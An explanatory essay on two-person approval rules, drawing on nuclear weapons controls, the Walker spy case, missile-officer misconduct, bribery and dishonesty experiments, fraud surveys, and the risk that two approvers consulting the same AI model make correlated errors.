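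Some of the enforcement is physical. In American missile silos, the two launch keys are too far apart for one person to turn both in the time allowed, according to President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*. Someone with two identity badges still could not launch alone.

The military protects cryptographic material, such as the keys for secret communications, in a similar way. *Two-Person Integrity*, a training text, calls for two authorised people whenever anyone handles the material, and two combination locks on the container, with nobody allowed to hold both combinations. The U.S. Air Force has applied such rules to all Top Secret keys and the equipment that generates them.

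John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold cryptographic material to the Soviet Union from at least 1967 until he retired in 1976, according to the CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case*. Laura Heath asked in her thesis why the Navy's system was so defenceless against one sailor acting alone; Schneier reproduces the abstract in *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System*. A second lock, opened by a different person, would have made Walker's work harder. But his ring included Jerry Whitworth, a friend who also had access to cryptographic material, and two spies on the same shift could have opened both locks.

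### Screening that continues after appointment

The military tries to keep people like Walker and Whitworth out of these jobs. Under the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), a certifying official judges each candidate after a background investigation, a drug test, a personal interview, and a review of health and personnel records. Candidates must be dependable, emotionally stable and technically competent, and must have "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty".

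The checks continue for as long as the person holds the job. Investigators repeat the background investigation every five years. Certified people must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability, and agree to let officials examine medical, police and credit records. An official who has not been able to observe someone for a while uses other means to assess them, such as another interview or drug test. An official who has doubts can suspend a person for up to three months at first and up to a year in all.

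North Korean workers who get through an employer's hiring checks would find this much harder to pass. But few companies could justify such intrusion for people who approve invoices. The duty to report colleagues also has a drawback, because people may hide an illness or a debt if they expect to lose their job over it.

When a background investigation is still under way, an official may grant an interim certificate, but two people with interim certificates may not form a team. That way, if the member with the interim certificate turns out to be unsuitable, the other has at least been through the full process. A company could easily copy this rule by never letting two new employees approve the same payment.

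The second rule, in the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), concerns the few people who know how someone might defeat a nuclear weapon's safeguards and cause an unauthorised detonation. They cannot serve on two-person teams that may have access to a weapon. Approvers need enough knowledge to recognise a wrong act, but a person who knows the safeguards' weaknesses is also better able to exploit them. For the same reason, the engineer who designed a software company's approval system might be a poor choice of approver.

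Even with this screening, two team members may both have been certified on the same person's judgement, because the programme makes the unit's commander solely accountable for deciding who is fit for duty.

### Missile officers who covered for each other

In 2013 the Air Force punished four missile officers over two incidents in which a crew left the blast door of an underground launch centre open while one of its two members slept. Officers on a 24-hour shift may take turns sleeping, but only with the door closed, because an intruder would otherwise face only one officer who was awake.

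In one incident, a maintenance worker entered the launch centre at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and found the crew's deputy commander asleep. The deputy at first denied it, then confessed and said her crew commander had encouraged her to lie, according to *4 Air Force officers punished for breaking nukes rules*, an Associated Press report carried by CBS News. In the other case, at Minot in North Dakota, an officer admitted doing the same thing "a few" times before without getting caught.

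The Air Force said other safeguards had kept the missiles secure, and an intruder would have had to get past guards and a controlled elevator to reach the door. But the two officers were supposed to check each other, and both benefited from breaking the rule because each could sleep without having to close a heavy door. The person who reported them did not benefit from the arrangement.

A larger failure emerged at Malmstrom a few months later. Investigators looking into alleged drug activity found test answers and other material on missile officers' phones (Harper, 2014, *9 nuclear missile wing leaders fired; commander resigns*). The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force leaders announce accountability actions, way forward for ICBM force* gave an initial count of 92 implicated crew members and acknowledged "systemic issues". The final count was 100, and the Air Force cleared nine of them, according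 to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Malmstrom Cheating Investigation Wraps Up*.

The cheating was on proficiency tests, so it weakened the evidence that officers could recognise a wrong act by their partner, though it doesn't prove that they lacked the knowledge. An unrelated investigation uncovered the cheating, which shows that a duty to report colleagues can fail when a practice becomes common.

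### Bribing one official or two

Banks and governments often call two-person approval the *four-eyes principle*. Anti-corruption bodies recommend it because they assume two officials are harder to bribe than one. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schickora, 2011) tested this assumption with 192 participants at the University of Munich and found the reverse.

In the game, a briber can offer an official up to 12 units of money, and the experimenter triples whatever the briber offers. An official who rejects the bribe keeps only the original amount, and the rest goes to the public. An official who accepts can then do the briber a favour, which earns the briber 16 units, costs the official 4 and costs the public 24. With a bribe of 5, a completed deal gives

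briber: 16 − 5 = 11

official: (3 × 5) − 4 = 11

public: −24

The public loses more than the two partners gain. An official can take the money and do nothing, which pays 15 instead of 11. A purely selfish official would do this every time, so a briber who expected it would offer nothing. Corruption therefore needs trust between the partners, which can develop because they play ten rounds together.

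In the four-eyes version, two officials first decided separately. If they disagreed, they learned of each other's choice and decided again, then had a minute to exchange messages. If they still disagreed, the honest choice took effect, so either official could veto the dishonest one.

| Who decided | Corrupt deals completed | Average bribe offered |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 25% | 3.2 units |
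| Two officials, each receiving the full tripled bribe | 47% | 3.6 units |
| Two officials, splitting the bribe and the cost | 42% | 4.2 units |

If each official independently had a 25% chance of agreeing, both would agree about 6% of the time (0.25²). The actual rate was around seven times as high, though the comparison is rough because larger bribes succeeded more often. Pairs did slightly fewer favours than individuals for small bribes and many more for large ones, which encouraged bribers to pay well. Schickora concluded from the officials' messages that arguments about profit displaced concern for the public.

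The experiment left out much of what restrains real officials. Nobody could go to prison or lose a career, and an honest official could block a deal but not report the partner. The instructions avoided words like "bribe". The same people also stayed together for all ten rounds, which rotation is supposed to prevent.

By contrast, Fan, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?*, found that adding a second official to a bribery game significantly reduced corruption, because bribers were less sure what would happen. The benefit disappeared when the game included an intermediary who knew the lowest bribe the official would accept. Requiring two people on the briber's side has had no effect when people play a bribery game once, but has led to smaller bribes when they play it repeatedly.

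Uncertainty may explain part of the disagreement. A second official makes bribery harder as long as the briber, or the first official, can't predict what the second will do. Playing ten rounds with the same partner removes much of that uncertainty, as does using a well-informed go-between.

A dice game gives more direct evidence about partners. One player rolls a die in private and reports the number, then the other does the same. If the numbers match, each player receives that number in euros. Honest pairs would report a match in one round out of six, or 17%, but real pairs did so in about 80% of rounds. People who rolled and reported both numbers alone also lied, claiming a match in about 55% of rounds, so having a partner increased the lying.

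*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) pooled 87,771 decisions by 10,923 people in games of this kind. Participants lied more when their partners lied and as a game went on, and less when lying harmed a third party. Many of these games reward both partners for the same lie, so they are weak evidence about an approver who gains nothing from a false approval. They are more relevant to the missile officers, who both wanted to sleep.

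### What fraud cases leave out

Real fraud cases seem a better guide than games. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners regularly surveys its members about frauds they have investigated. In recent editions of its *Report to the Nations*, roughly half the cases involved more than one offender, and these had a considerably higher median loss than cases with a single offender.

The survey covers only frauds that were committed and discovered. It omits any fraud that an employee decided against because a second person would have to sign, so it doesn't show that approval rules are ineffective.

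A high share of collusion among fraud cases can be a sign that a control works. Suppose that without any controls, some companies would suffer 100 frauds by individuals and 10 by groups, so collusion would account for 9% of cases. The companies then require a second approver, which prevents 90 of the individual frauds and none of the group frauds. Collusion now accounts for half of the remaining 20 cases, although the rule has prevented more than four-fifths of the frauds.

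The larger losses are also hard to interpret. Collusion may let people steal more, or people may recruit an accomplice only when there is a lot to steal.

### Making collusion harder to arrange

*Random pairing* uses the uncertainty that Fan and colleagues observed. A dishonest employee who knows who the second approver will be only has to approach that person. If software chooses from 20 colleagues only when the request arrives, the employee has to recruit 10 in advance for an even chance of success. If each person approached has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report rises from 10% with one person to 65% with 10 (1 − 0.9¹⁰). This argument rests on arithmetic and a laboratory result, and I know of no comparable figures from real workplaces.

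*Rotation* has stronger experimental support. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy* (Abbink, 2004) compared bribery between fixed partners with bribery between partners who changed every round. Changing partners cut bribes by almost half and the harmful decisions they caused by two-thirds. But rotation also moves people away from work they understand, which makes a new approver easy to fool, even if hard to corrupt. A company should therefore rotate people among jobs in which they can all recognise a wrong act.

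*Compulsory leave* can expose frauds that need regular attention, such as hiding a missing payment each week. Somebody else has to do the absent employee's work, or the employee can resume hiding the fraud when they return. Two approvers who may be colluding should also be away at the same time for part of their leave, since one could otherwise cover for the other. In the fraud examiners' surveys, job rotation and compulsory leave are associated with smaller losses. Companies that adopt these measures probably have better controls in general, so the surveys can't show how much of the difference is due to leave.

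The evidence for *separate reporting lines* comes mostly from individual cases. At Malmstrom, the deputy who lied was junior to a crew commander who wanted her to lie. A maintenance worker exposed the open door, and criminal investigators found the cheating. Neither the worker nor the investigators depended on the crew for approval or promotion. Two approvers from different departments have a similar advantage if neither department head can punish both of them.

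*Protected dissent* takes more than a right to refuse. Schickora's officials each had a veto, but it usually made no difference because they agreed with each other. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments in the 1950s, participants went along about a third of the time when everyone else in the group gave the same wrong answer to an easy question. When one ally answered correctly, they went along only about a quarter as often. This suggests that a third person who receives objections in confidence could be an ally for an approver who has doubts. Hiding the first approver's verdict from the second also helps, as with face matches.

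### Two honest approvers with the same AI model

None of these measures helps when both approvers are honest but ask the same AI model what to do, because if the model is wrong, both get the wrong advice.

People already delegate work that they are supposed to do themselves. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33–46% of the online workers they paid to summarise research abstracts had used a language model. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), Zhang, Xu and Alvero found that about a third of the survey participants they questioned had used AI to help answer open-ended questions. A finance director has more to lose from a careless approval than people doing small writing tasks for modest pay, but also has a long queue of requests and better AI tools than those workers had.

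Expertise offers only partial protection from bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists breast scans with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%.

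These figures show how two judgements can become nearly one. Suppose an AI model wrongly recommends approval for 5% of requests, and each approver follows a wrong recommendation 80% of the time. (The example ignores mistakes that people make without the model's help.) One approver alone would let through 4% of requests by mistake. The results for two approvers depend on where their advice comes from:

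| Source of advice | Calculation | Both approve wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 | 3.2% |
| Two models, where the second errs on half the requests that mislead the first | 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 | 1.6% |
| Two models with unrelated errors | (0.05 × 0.8)² | 0.16% |

When both approvers rely on the same model, adding the second approver only reduces the risk from 4% to 3.2%. The model can lead both of them into the same error, even though each can sincerely say that they made their own decision.

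Giving the second approver a different company's model should help, but probably less than the last row suggests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes as each other, even when different companies had built them.

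Newer models make fewer mistakes, so the total risk may fall even if the remaining errors overlap more. But those errors matter a great deal for an approval rule, because a fraudster will look for a request that the models get wrong. A false invoice that one model accepts may well get past another.

As with deepfake detectors, a better defence is to have people record their own view before they see the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several designs that make people think before accepting a model's suggestion, including asking them to decide first. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than simply showing the model's explanations did, but they did not eliminate it. People also tended to dislike the designs that worked best.

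If the system records each approver's first answer, it can also send a payment request to a third person when an approver refuses it and then changes their mind after reading the AI's advice. Without that record, the log would show only two approvals. Approvers should base their first answers on the original documents, because an AI-written summary would let the same model influence those answers too.

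An approver can still paste the documents into a chatbot before recording a supposedly independent view. A company could test for this by occasionally inserting a false request that it knows the common models would approve, and stopping it before any money moves. If both approvers accept most of these requests, the company learns that its second approval adds little.
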